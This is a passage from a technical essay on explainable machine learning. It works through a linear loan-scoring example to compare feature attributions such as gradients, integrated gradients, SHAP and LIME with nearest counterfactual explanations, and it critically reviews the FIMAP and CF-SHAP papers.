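# When a feature attribution points toward the nearest counterfactual

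## Attributions, counterfactuals and the geometry of a linear classifier

A feature attribution assigns a number to each input feature of a machine-learning model to show how much that feature mattered to a single prediction. A counterfactual explanation explains the same prediction by presenting another input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. Researchers use both mainly on models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that the two kinds of explanation differ in form and in how they are produced, and that researchers have largely studied them separately.

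For a model with ten inputs, an attribution is a vector of ten numbers, and so is the difference between a counterfactual and the original input. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat this difference as an attribution in its own right in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. Since both vectors belong to the same space, it makes sense to ask whether they lie along the same line. Some researchers hold that they do but point in opposite directions, because the attribution points toward whatever supports the prediction and the shortest path to a different prediction leads away from it. How far this is right depends on the attribution, the distance, the model and the features. A linear model with two inputs is enough to introduce all four.

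### A linear score with two features

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from two features of each applicant, x1 and x2, for both of which a higher value means more risk:

f = 2x1 + x2 - 8

The lender refuses the loan when f is positive and grants it otherwise. An applicant at (5, 3) scores 10 + 3 - 8 = 5, so the lender refuses.

A linear score has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Here w = (2, 1) and b = -8. Each weight is the amount the score changes when its feature increases by one unit, so one more unit of x1 adds 2 to any applicant's risk score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. With two features it is a line, here 2x1 + x2 = 8, and with more features it is a hyperplane. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. For example, the points (3, 2) and (4, 0) both lie on the line, and the step between them, (1,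 -2), has a dot product with w of 2 - 2 = 0.

Here f is the score of the class the model predicts, in this case refusal. The score starts positive, and a counterfactual has to bring it to zero or below.

### Weights and the gradient

In a nonlinear model, the closest analogue of a weight is a component of the gradient, which is the partial derivative of the score with respect to one input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these derivatives in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. If the score of a class were w·x + b, with x the image, the sizes of the entries of w would rank the pixels by importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near any particular image by a linear function whose coefficients are the partial derivatives. One backward pass through the network computes all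 of them, and the resulting picture is called a saliency map.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs only a small change to have a big effect on the score, which is close to a counterfactual. But their maps take the absolute value of each derivative, and for colour images the largest absolute value across the colour channels. This removes the sign, which is needed to tell whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. Comparing a gradient with a counterfactual therefore requires the signed version.

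The signed gradient of the loan score is (2, 1) at every point, so an applicant who is narrowly rejected and one who scores 50 get the same attribution.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to using gradients as attributions because a gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. Their example is f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though the output would have been 0 instead of 1 had x been 0. This is a defect if the attribution is meant to explain why the output is 1 and not 0, but not if it is meant to describe the effect of a small change at x = 2.

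### Contributions and the background

The answer to the second question is a contribution, meaning the part of the score that a feature's value accounts for, relative to some other value it might have had. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For the applicant at (5, 3), the products are 10 and 3. They add up to 13, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 5 and the score of -8 for someone at (0, 0). The products are therefore contributions relative to an applicant whose features are both zero.

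We could instead choose the average applicant as the background, say at (2, 2) with a score of -2. The contributions are then 2 × (5 - 2) = 6 and 1 × (3 - 2) = 1, and their sum, 7, is again the difference between the two scores. The weights are unchanged, but the contribution vector (6, 1) does not point in the same direction as the weight vector (2, 1).

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the requirement that contributions sum to the difference in score "completeness", and describe it as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Complete attributions for the same input can still differ a lot, and each can be correct for the background it uses. For example, a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x1·x2, gives 1 at the input (1, 1). Against the background (0, 0), the method described next credits each feature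 with a half. Against (1, 0), it credits everything to x2, since x1 is already 1 in the background.

That method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a repair for the flat-function problem. It starts at the background input m, walks in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

contribution of feature i = (x_i - m_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (m + α(x - m)) dα

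Here α runs from 0 at the background to 1 at the input. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. For the flat function, with background 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, so the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the function. For a linear score, the gradient is constant along the line, so its average is w_i and the contribution is w_i (x_i - m_i).

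### SHAP's average over coalitions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take their rule for dividing up the score from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Their method is SHAP, and its players are the features. They join one at a time, in some order. When a feature joins, it takes its actual value, and it gets credit for the change that this makes to the expected score. The order can matter, so the method averages the credit over all possible orders. Written as a sum over coalitions S of features that have already joined, out of d features in total, the contribution of feature i is

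φ_i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected score with the features in S at their actual values and the others unknown. The factor in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two features can join in only two orders, and the loan example takes four evaluations. Before any feature joins, the expected score is that of the average applicant, -2. The score is f(5, 2) = 4 with only x1 at its actual value, f(2, 3) = -1 with only x2 at its actual value, and 5 with both. Feature x1 adds 4 - (-2) = 6 if it joins first and 5 - (-1) = 6 if it joins second. Feature x2 adds 1 in either order, so the contributions are 6 and 1.

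That the order made no difference is a consequence of linearity. Whatever has joined before, the arrival of feature i replaces the term w_i m_i by w_i x_i and leaves the rest alone. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so for a linear model with independent features SHAP has the closed form

φ_i = w_i (x_i - m_i)

where m is the background mean. Lundberg and Lee credit the observation to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their statement of it has a slip in the constant. They give the starting point, to which the contributions are added, as b, but it has to be the average score. In the loan example b would give -8 + 7 = -1, and the applicant's score is 5, which is what -2 + 7 comes to.

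Independence matters because Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation. If applicants with a high x1 tend to have a high x2, then fixing x1 at 5 also raises the expected value of x2, and the attribution to x1 includes some of the effect of x2. The version Sarpong and Commey call interventional instead draws the unknown features from the background without regard to the known ones. The closed form then holds for a linear model even when features are correlated. The survey notes that the two versions agree only when features are independent, and that researchers still dispute which is preferable.

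Integrated gradients starting from m gives exactly the same result as the SHAP formula on any linear score. The two methods can differ on more complex models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x1, x2), with background (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the entire change to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the straight line between them, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature.

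### LIME's local linear fit

The remaining method can produce either weights or contributions, depending on its settings. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It generates variations on the input, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more influence to variations that resemble the original. The coefficients of this surrogate are the attribution. Formally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

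Σ over samples z of π(z) (f(z) - g(z'))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) = exp(-D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the sample gets further from x, z' is a simplified description of the sample, and Ω penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features that the surrogate may use.

The meaning of the coefficients depends mostly on z'. Ribeiro and colleagues use a binary vector that records whether each feature is present, such as whether a word is in the text or whether a patch of the image is visible or grey. In the loan example, if an absent feature takes the average applicant's value, the four possible samples have scores of 5, 4, -1 and -2. The linear function -2 + 6z'1 + z'2 fits all four exactly, so without a complexity penalty the coefficients are the contributions, 6 and 1, whatever the value of σ. If the surrogate is instead fitted to the numerical values of x1 and x2 at points scattered around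 (5, 3), the coefficients are the weights, 2 and 1. "The LIME attribution" of a prediction is therefore ambiguous unless we specify how LIME represented the samples.

### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had a legal problem in mind: what could a company tell a person about an automated decision without disclosing the algorithm? Their opening example is an applicant whose income of £30,000 led to a refusal and who would have got the loan with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation, as they define it, names other values of some variables under which the model would have returned a different score, with all other variables constant. Ideally it changes the values as little as possible. To find one, they hold the model fixed and search over inputs x', solving

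min over x', max over λ: λ (f(x') - y')² + d(x, x')

The first term penalises any gap between the new score and a target y'. The second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, the search solves for x' repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because a complicated model may have many local minima.

The user chooses the distance d, and the choice affects which counterfactual is nearest. Wachter and colleagues recommend summing the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. The squared Euclidean distance is easiest for a first calculation. They also tried it, again with a target score of 0, on a small neural network that predicts law students' grades.

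Put that distance and the target 0 into the objective, with a linear f. At the minimum the derivative with respect to x' vanishes, which gives

x' = x - λ f(x') w

So the step from x to x' is a multiple of w for every value of λ, and λ affects only its length. Applying f to both sides gives f(x') = f(x) / (1 + λ||w||²), where ||w||² is the sum of the squared weights. As λ grows the remaining score goes to zero, and the solution tends to

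x' = x - f(x) w / ||w||²

For the refused applicant, f(x) is 5 and ||w||² is 4 + 1 = 5. With λ = 1, the search stops at about (3.33, 2.17), where the score is 0.83. With λ = 10, it stops at about (3.04, 2.02). As λ grows, the stopping point approaches (5, 3) - (2, 1) = (3, 2), where the score is zero and the lender grants the loan.

The geometry gives the same result. Any step s that reaches the boundary must lower the score by f(x), so w·s = -f(x). A step of a given length lowers a linear score most when it points directly opposite to w, and it then lowers the score by ||w|| times its length. There is therefore exactly one shortest step to the boundary, which points opposite to w and has length f(x)/||w||. For the applicant, this length is 5/√5, or about 2.24. Lowering x1 alone would take a step of 2.5, and lowering x2 alone would take a step of 5.

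The counterfactual direction is therefore -w, which has a cosine similarity of -1 with the gradient. This holds for any number of features and any starting point on the refused side. The formula does not include the average applicant, so moving the background changes every SHAP contribution but not the nearest counterfactual.

### Whose score

The minus sign comes from explaining the score of the predicted class. Suppose the lender reports a creditworthiness score, h = 8 - 2x1 - x2, and grants the loan when h is zero or more, so every decision stays the same. The applicant at (5, 3) now scores -5, and the gradient, (-2, -1), points toward the nearest counterfactual without being negated. The contributions relative to (2, 2) become -6 and -1. The projection formula still gives (3, 2) as the nearest counterfactual, because f(x) and w both change sign and the changes cancel.

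Both sign conventions are in use. In one of the examples Fokkema and colleagues use to present their framework, the score is positive for the class the user wants, so a helpful attribution points toward the counterfactual. A saliency map of the predicted class points away from it. If one paper reports that attributions and counterfactuals agree and another reports that they are opposite, the first thing to check is which convention each paper uses.

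With more than two classes, we also have to choose which rival class to move toward. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, and Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score of a single class. But a model that picks the highest score changes its answer where two scores tie, so the f in the projection formula has to be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival. Moving against the gradient of the predicted class's score alone lowers that score, but it may not be the shortest way to give another class the highest score.

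## The view that one vector is the negative of the other

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) conclude in *FIMAP* that the vector of feature contributions to a model's output is the negative of the direction from the input to its nearest counterfactual. An earlier version of the same work, *EMAP* (2019), presented an input's minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that makes a classifier change its answer, as the explanation of the input's classification. The direction of that perturbation is therefore the direction to the nearest counterfactual.

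### The argument

A model's classification of an input depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundary, and the minimal perturbation points from the input to the nearest point on that boundary. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues argue that the features that make up most of this perturbation must also have contributed most to the original classification. If every feature were changed by the same amount, the features that did most to push the input into the other class should be the same ones that did most to keep it in its original class.

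On this view, one vector has two uses. Its negative gives importance scores to someone debugging the model, and the vector itself shows an applicant what would have to change. The authors think the vector is arguably easier to interpret when used the second way than the weights of a local linear model are. They also regard counterfactual explanations as adversarial examples with extra requirements, such as plausible and feasible changes. They argue that if we drop those requirements, we can treat feature importance as a special case of a counterfactual explanation.

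However, changing every feature by the same amount tests the weights. For the refused loan applicant at (5, 3), this makes the effect of x1 twice that of x2, whereas their contributions relative to the average applicant were 6 and 1. So the argument works if a feature's "contribution" means the effect of changing it a little, but it needs more support if the word means what it does in SHAP.

The authors make the geometry precise with a logistic surrogate, which turns a linear score into a probability. Its weights point toward the class whose probability it reports so, as with the refused loan applicant, the shortest way out of that class is anti-parallel to them, although its length may differ. (For an input on the other side of the boundary the two are parallel, unless we explain the score of the predicted class.)

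Chapman-Rounds and colleagues say that this "should be clear", and the claim is right. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proves by Lagrangian duality that the closest counterfactual of a linear classifier is x - (w·x)w, if w has length 1 and the score has no constant term. This is a special case of the projection formula for the loan example. To help the reader visualise the claim, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues add a footnote in which a linear perturbation network fits a separate regression line to the reversed labels in each dimension. Taken literally, the footnote would give the wrong direction whenever the features are correlated, because separate regressions do not recover the weights of a joint model.

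This argument extends easily to LIME, which assumes that a linear model can be accurate near any given input. If all the training data came from the neighbourhood of one input, the linear surrogate would be the one LIME fits, and the perturbation would be the negative of its coefficients.

For a nonlinear surrogate, the argument relies on a penalty on the size of the perturbation. A short perturbation can reach only nearby parts of the boundary, and the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. If the boundary is nearly flat in that region, its normal there is the direction a local linear model would find. The result therefore depends on the boundary being reasonably well approximated by flat pieces.

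### Two networks, trained one after the other

The method needs only a dataset of inputs x_n and the black-box model's label y_n, either 0 or 1, for each input.

In the first stage, a neural network called the surrogate is trained to predict those labels, and S(x) is the probability it assigns to class 1. The surrogate is needed because the black box may have no usable gradient, as with a random forest, or may be unavailable for further queries.

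In the second stage the surrogate's parameters stay frozen. A second network takes an input x_n and outputs a perturbation p(x_n) with one number per feature. The training program adds this perturbation to the input, passes the sum through the surrogate and compares the result with the opposite label, 1 - y_n. Since the surrogate is differentiable, the error can flow back through it to the second network, whose parameters then change so as to minimise

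Σ over n of { -(1 - y_n) log S(x_n + p(x_n)) - y_n log[1 - S(x_n + p(x_n))] + λ|p(x_n)|² }

The first logarithm applies only to inputs from class 0 and rewards perturbations that make them look like class 1, while the second does the reverse for inputs from class 1. The last term multiplies the distance by λ to penalise large perturbations, so a larger λ means a smaller perturbation. In the objective of Wachter and colleagues, a larger λ had the opposite effect because it multiplied the gap between the score and its target.

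The formula printed in *FIMAP* includes only the first logarithm. Taken literally, it leaves only the penalty term for inputs of class 1, so training would not push the second network to move them. The surrogate ends in a softmax layer, which outputs one probability per class, so the printed formula is presumably shorthand for a sum over both classes.

The surrogate network has three fully connected layers of 200 units, and the perturbation network has four of 100. These sizes were chosen for simplicity and not tuned. For categorical features, the method draws new categories instead of adding p(x).

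The second network is needed because the gradient from one backward pass through the surrogate describes only the original input and does not show how far away the boundary is. The gradient of the surrogate's probability also almost vanishes wherever the surrogate is very confident. The perturbation network has to find a point where the class does change, and it learns to do this for all inputs at once. A new explanation therefore takes a single forward pass, whereas the method of Wachter and colleagues runs a new search for every input.

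### Direction and length in the linear case

How close does this loss come to producing a minimal perturbation? With a linear surrogate we can work it out. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-f(x))) the probability, and x an input from class 1. Suppose also that the second network is flexible enough to output the best p for every input. The loss for this input is log(1 + e^(f(x+p))) + λ|p|², and setting its derivative to zero gives

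p = -[S(x + p) / 2λ] w

The factor in brackets is always positive, so the perturbation is anti-parallel to the weights for any λ and any number of features. This is stronger than the paper's claim in one respect, because the direction is right even if the perturbation is not minimal or stops before the boundary.

The perturbation has the right length to end on the boundary, where S = ½, only if λ = ||w||²/(4f(x)), which depends on the input. For the loan applicant at (5, 3), f(x) and ||w||² are both 5, so the right λ is 0.25, and the formula gives p = (-2, -1), the shortest step to approval.

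An applicant at (4, 1) has a risk score of 1 and needs a step of (-0.4, -0.2). If λ stays at 0.25, the loss is lowest at about (-0.90, -0.45), a step more than twice as long. An applicant at (7, 4) has a score of 10. With the same λ, the perturbation that minimizes the loss leaves her with a score of about 1.6, so the lender still refuses her. No single λ makes the perturbation minimal for all three applicants, although all three perturbations have the right direction.

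When the surrogate is not linear, the same calculation holds with w replaced by the gradient of the surrogate's score at x + p. The perturbation is then opposite to the gradient at its endpoint, while LIME describes the area around its starting point. This difference hardly matters if neither the boundary nor the score curves much between the two points, so the argument depends on the perturbation being short.

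### Agreement with LIME on two features

The main experiment uses the half-moons data, a standard two-feature dataset in which the classes form interlocking crescents. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy points and trained a random forest of 200 trees on 8,000 of them. The forest's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 on the other 2,000. The surrogate reproduced 98.1% of the forest's labels on the test set. The perturbation network had an "adversarial accuracy" of 97.7%, so it did not produce a counterfactual for a small share of the points.

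They then explained 2,000 randomly sampled points with LIME and with their own method, reversed the sign of the perturbations, and measured the angle between each pair of vectors. The mean cosine similarity was 0.936, or 0.964 without the shortest 10% of the perturbations, which lie along the decision boundary.

A cosine of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees, and one of 0.964 to about 15. But high values are fairly easy to reach with only two features. If two explanations agree only on the sign of each feature, both arrows fall in the same quarter of the plane. If their angles within that quarter are independent and uniformly distributed, their average cosine is 8/π², or about 0.81. The half-moons result is clearly higher, so the two methods agree on more than signs.

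Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also promise to describe a second, hand-crafted synthetic dataset in the results section, but it does not appear there. This one comparison on two features is therefore the only measured support in the main text for the abstract's claim that the method recovers the output of feature-weighting methods in continuous feature spaces.

If mean agreement on the half-moons data is 0.936 with the points near the boundary and 0.964 without them, then the 10% of points closest to the boundary must have averaged about 0.68. But the geometry predicts that agreement should be highest there, because an input near the boundary is close to its nearest counterfactual, so the gradient at the input and the boundary normal should almost coincide.

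A likely reason is that the perturbation network is continuous. The best perturbation points across the boundary from either side, so its direction reverses there. In the linear case this reversal is a jump, because p does not shrink to zero as the score does. A network with ReLU units cannot jump, so it has to pass through short vectors whose directions may mean very little. If this is right, 0.964 is a fairer measure of the claim than 0.936, because it leaves out points where the network fails for a reason unrelated to the claim. The method's directions would also be least reliable for people whom the model only narrowly refuses.

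The paper presents the short vectors as an advantage, because they mark predictions close to the boundary that a user may want to examine further, possibly with a slower method. LIME's coefficients don't indicate which predictions are close to the boundary.

The method is also much faster than LIME once trained. LIME needed 214 seconds for its 2,000 explanations. The two-network method needed 53.5 seconds of training and then 0.0132 seconds for the same number, which makes it about 16,000 times faster excluding training and four times faster including it. The paper's introduction claims a speedup of five orders of magnitude after accounting for constant overheads, which is more than these figures show, and the abstract claims one order of magnitude. At these speeds, the method's total time, including training, equals LIME's at about 500 explanations and is a tenth of LIME's at about 5,000.

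### Which LIME the perturbations matched

The comparison used the "off-the-shelf" LIME toolkit, and the paper reports no settings for it. They matter a great deal, because by default LIME does not fit its surrogate to the numerical values of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for tables of data. It divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training points. The surrogate then sees only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original input, feature by feature. For a linear model and a large number of samples, they prove that the coefficient of feature i approaches

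w_i × (mean of feature i in the input's own bin - average of its means in the other bins)

Suppose that in the loan example the four bins of each feature have means of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. An applicant at (3.5, 1.5) has a risk score of 0.5, so the lender refuses her. Her x1 is in the top bin, whose mean is 2 above the average of the others, and her x2 is in the second bin, whose mean is 0.67 below the average of the others. The coefficients are therefore 4 and -0.67. Reversing their signs to get a counterfactual direction gives one that lowers x1 and raises x2, but raising x2 increases her risk score. The shortest step to approval lowers both features.

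Garreau and von Luxburg describe these coefficients as proportional to those of the linear model, and count this in LIME's favour. This is true of each feature separately, but every feature has its own factor, which can be negative or zero, so the two vectors need not point the same way. The abstract of their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), likewise describes the coefficients as proportional to the gradient, while the theorem has a separate factor for each feature. In one experiment in the later paper, with ten features and evenly spread data, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero while the linear model and the input stayed the same.

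The half-moons result probably came from LIME with binning turned off. With the default four bins per feature, the two features make 16 cells, and every point in a cell gets the same explanation apart from sampling noise. The signs are also a problem. One of the crescents extends further to the left, and at its left end a low value of x1 counts in favour of its class. The weight of x1 is negative there, but the binned coefficient is positive because being in the leftmost bin supports the prediction. If we draw the binned coefficients as an arrow, its horizontal part points toward the boundary instead of away from it. It is hard to see how explanations of this kind could average a cosine of 0.936 with the reversed perturbations.

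Garreau and von Luxburg report, from work by Agarwal and colleagues, that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient methods. The half-moons experiment is then evidence that a minimal perturbation points opposite to an estimate of the local weights. The result is substantial because neither method had access to a gradient of the forest. It does not apply to LIME in its default configuration, whose coefficients resemble contributions. LIME may also be an unreliable standard for comparison, because Garreau and von Luxburg found that binned LIME can give misleading explanations of models that divide the input space into regions, as the trees in a forest do.

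### Digits and the extension to SHAP

For a test with many more features, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues used only the 8s and 3s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They again trained a forest of 200 trees, which had an F-score of 0.98, and then the same two networks as before. The surrogate reproduced 98.3% of the forest's labels, and the adversarial accuracy was 97.5%. The perturbations are easy to understand, since the network erases part of the strokes on the left to turn an 8 into a 3 and partly fills in the gaps to turn a 3 into an 8.

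These perturbations are not minimal, however. In one of the paper's two examples, the surrogate gives an 8 a probability of 0.9902 of being an 8 before the perturbation and 0.000 afterwards, far past the class boundary at 0.5. In log-odds, the scale of the score f, this is a fall from 4.6 to below -7.6. If the score fell evenly along the way, less than two-fifths of the perturbation would have been enough to change the class. The other example, a 3 that becomes an 8, overshoots by less and ends with a probability of 0.891 for the new class.

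The extra length is unsurprising, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the new class, even after the label has changed. Some margin is useful, because the surrogate and the forest sometimes disagree, and a perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary might not cross the forest's. Both published examples do change the forest's answer. If the boundary were flat, the extra length would not distort the direction. But for nonlinear surrogates, the paper's argument depends on the perturbation being short enough to stay local, and here it is more than twice as long as it seems to need to be.

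The main text of *FIMAP* does not compare the MNIST perturbations with any attribution, so it does not test the claim directly on images. The paper also reports no test against SHAP, although its conclusion says the method's output matches SHAP's, as well as LIME's, after a change of sign. It describes the appendix only as a further comparison with LIME. MNIST would have been a natural choice for the comparison with SHAP because, as Chapman-Rounds and colleagues mention, Lundberg and Lee had used the same task of telling 8s from 3s.

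The paper connects the claim to SHAP through a classification of methods. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction with a linear function of binary variables. But two methods of this form can assign different numbers to the same features, so agreement with one version of LIME is weak evidence of agreement with SHAP.

The simplest test would have been to find the nearest counterfactuals. With two features, this only requires evaluating the forest on a fine grid and picking, for each input, the closest point with a different label. Comparing these points with LIME's coefficients would test the claim directly, and comparing them with the perturbations would show how accurate the networks were. Without this test, the remaining gap of about 21 degrees on the half-moons data could mean that the claim is only roughly true there, or that the surrogate, the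 perturbation network or LIME was inaccurate.

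## The view that they coincide only after both are redefined

The claim of Chapman-Rounds and colleagues cannot hold in general with SHAP's usual background, because SHAP's contributions depend on the average applicant and the nearest counterfactual does not. Researchers at J.P. Morgan brought SHAP and counterfactuals into agreement by changing both. They gave SHAP a background made of counterfactuals, applied it to the decision instead of the score, and changed how they counted feature importance from counterfactuals. They then proved that the two results are equal if the counterfactuals meet a certain condition.

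### Counterfactuals as the background

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) starts from a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. With the training set as background, SHAP compares her with everybody in it, including people very unlike her. Suppose that in the loan example she is at (5, 1), with a risk score of 3. Relative to the average applicant at (2, 2), her contributions are 6 and -1, so her low x2 reduces her risk by comparison. But this doesn't show her what to change, because her nearest counterfactual is (3.8, 0.4), which lowers x2 further.

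Their remedy, Counterfactual SHAP or CF-SHAP, uses a set of counterfactuals for this particular input as the background. The rest of the calculation stays the same, with

v(S) = average over counterfactuals x' of f(x_S, x'_rest)

where the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take their values from x'. If the nearest counterfactual is the only one in the set, the contributions of the applicant at (5, 1) become 2.4 and 0.6, and x2 no longer looks protective.

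The set can also consist of real applicants whom the model accepts. Albini and colleagues see this as an advantage over the perturbations of Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, which only have to change the predicted class and may produce an implausible input.

### Why the contributions need a trend

For a linear score, SHAP's closed form is w_i (x_i - m_i). Put the nearest counterfactual, x - f(x) w / ||w||², in the place of m, and the contribution of feature i becomes

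φ_i = w_i² f(x) / ||w||²

For the applicant at (5, 3), both f(x) and ||w||² are 5, so the contributions are 4 and 1.

Because a square cannot be negative, every feature the model uses counts toward the refusal. This is right in one sense, since every change on the shortest path lowers the risk score. But the contributions no longer show whether a feature should go up or down. Suppose another lender uses the score 2x1 - x2 - 2, so a higher x2 now reduces the risk. The same applicant again scores 5, and her nearest counterfactual is (3, 4). Her contributions are 2 × (5 - 3) = 4 and -1 × (3 - 4) = 1, the same as before, although she now has to raise x2 instead of lowering it.

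Albini and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of two inputs that have similar Shapley values, where one needs a lower value of the most important feature and the other a higher one. Their solution is to add a "derived trend" to the explanation:

τ_i = sign(average of x'_i over the counterfactuals - x_i)

The trend is -1 if the feature should go down, +1 if it should go up and 0 if the counterfactuals leave it unchanged on average. For the first lender the trends are (-1, -1), and for the second they are (-1, +1).

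In CF-SHAP, the Shapley values give the size of each contribution and the counterfactuals give its sign, called the trend. Multiplying the two gives (-4, -1) for the first lender, about 12.5 degrees away from the counterfactual direction (-2, -1), because squaring the weights exaggerates the larger one. In this linear case, we can correct the direction by taking the square root of each contribution before attaching its trend, but there is no such general correction for a nonlinear model.

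### Counterfactual-ability

To judge whether an attribution helps someone reverse a decision, Albini and colleagues define a score called counterfactual-ability. It needs two assumptions, one about how a person acts on an explanation and the other about what the action costs. Given the contributions φ and trends τ, an action function A lists the inputs that the person might try. The score is then

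counterfactual-ability = -c(x, x')

where x' is the cheapest input in A(x, φ, τ) that changes the decision, and c is the cost of getting there. A higher score means a cheaper route.

In their experiments A is a half-line starting at the applicant. She changes only the k features with the largest positive contributions, each in the direction of its trend, and keeps going until the decision changes. How she divides her effort among the k features is either proportional to their contributions or random. The cost is a shift in quantiles, so moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile costs the same for every feature, and the total is either a plain sum or a Euclidean length. (The printed equations for the half-line have an extra minus sign. Taken literally, it would send the applicant the wrong way, against the definition of the trend.)

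The loan example shows how the score behaves. Suppose one unit of x1 and one unit of x2 are the same shift in quantiles, and the applicant at (5, 3) divides her effort between the two features in proportion to one of three vectors. Whichever vector she follows, she lowers both features.

| Effort in proportion to | Step direction | Euclidean cost | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | (-2, -1) | 2.24 | 3.00 |
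| CF-SHAP, nearest counterfactual as background | (-4, -1) | 2.29 | 2.78 |
| SHAP, average applicant as background | (-6, -1) | 2.34 | 2.69 |

With the Euclidean cost, the weights do best because they lie along the shortest path, and CF-SHAP beats ordinary SHAP. With the summed cost, the order reverses because the lowest-cost change is to lower x1 alone, at a cost of 2.5, and ordinary SHAP comes closest to that. The score therefore depends on the cost function, and an attribution can score well without being parallel to the Euclidean counterfactual direction.

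The benchmark used three public datasets, covering home-equity credit lines (HELOC), Lending Club loans and wine quality ratings. Albini and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which is an ensemble of decision trees, on each dataset. They used the 100 nearest training points that received the other prediction as counterfactuals. They compared CF-SHAP with SHAP on three backgrounds that are the same for every case: the whole training set, the training points with the other label, and those with the other prediction. For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, they counted how often CF-SHAP had the higher counterfactual-ability and subtracted how often it had the lower.

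CF-SHAP did better than all three alternatives on all three datasets. Its lead tended to grow with the number of features the applicant could change, and it held under both ways of dividing the effort and both costs. The changed inputs it led to were also more plausible, meaning closer to real data points.

This is good evidence for the contributions and trends together, but it does not isolate the effect of the background. The alternatives have no derived trend, so the experimenters gave them a global one based on the correlation between each feature and the labels. If some applicants should raise a feature and others should lower it, a global trend misdirects one group whatever the contributions are. In the main results the effort was also random, so the contributions determined only which features changed, and the results do not test whether their relative sizes are right.

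### Redefining both explanations

A year later, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* when CF-SHAP equals an importance score that uses only counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues had proposed such a score, which Albini and colleagues call CF-Freq. A feature's CF-Freq score is the fraction of many counterfactuals generated for an input in which that feature's value changes.

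The two differ in what they measure. CF-SHAP divides up a score, while a counterfactual only has to change the decision. Write F for the decision, with F = 1 for a refusal and F = 0 for an approval. The first redefinition replaces f by F:

v(S) = average over counterfactuals x' of F(x_S, x'_rest)

The Shapley values of this game are called BIN-CF-SHAP, short for binary CF-SHAP. They always add up to 1, because F is 0 at every counterfactual and 1 at the original input. Changes in the score that don't change the decision have no effect on them.

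CF-Freq has no fixed total. A single counterfactual that changes five features gives each of them an importance of 1, for a total of 5. The second redefinition divides by the number of changes:

importance of feature i = average over x' of [1 if x'_i differs from x_i, otherwise 0] / (number of features that x' changes)

This is Norm-CF-Freq. It also adds up to 1.

Even so, Norm-CF-Freq and BIN-CF-SHAP can disagree. Albini and colleagues give an example with six binary features, all equal to 1, and a decision that is 1 when x1 is 1 and either x2 is 1 or x3 and x4 are both 1. The counterfactual sets the first five features to 0. Norm-CF-Freq gives each of the five an importance of 1/5. BIN-CF-SHAP gives 7/12 to x1, 3/12 to x2, 1/12 each to x3 and x4, and 0 to x5, which the model does not use. Norm-CF-Freq only counts changes, so it cannot distinguish a change that the counterfactual depends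 on from one included for realism or by accident.

### The condition and the proof

The missing condition is "maximal sparsity". A counterfactual is maximally sparse if giving any of its changed features their original values back, one or several at a time, restores the original decision. We can make any counterfactual maximally sparse by restoring original values until restoring any more would bring back the original decision.

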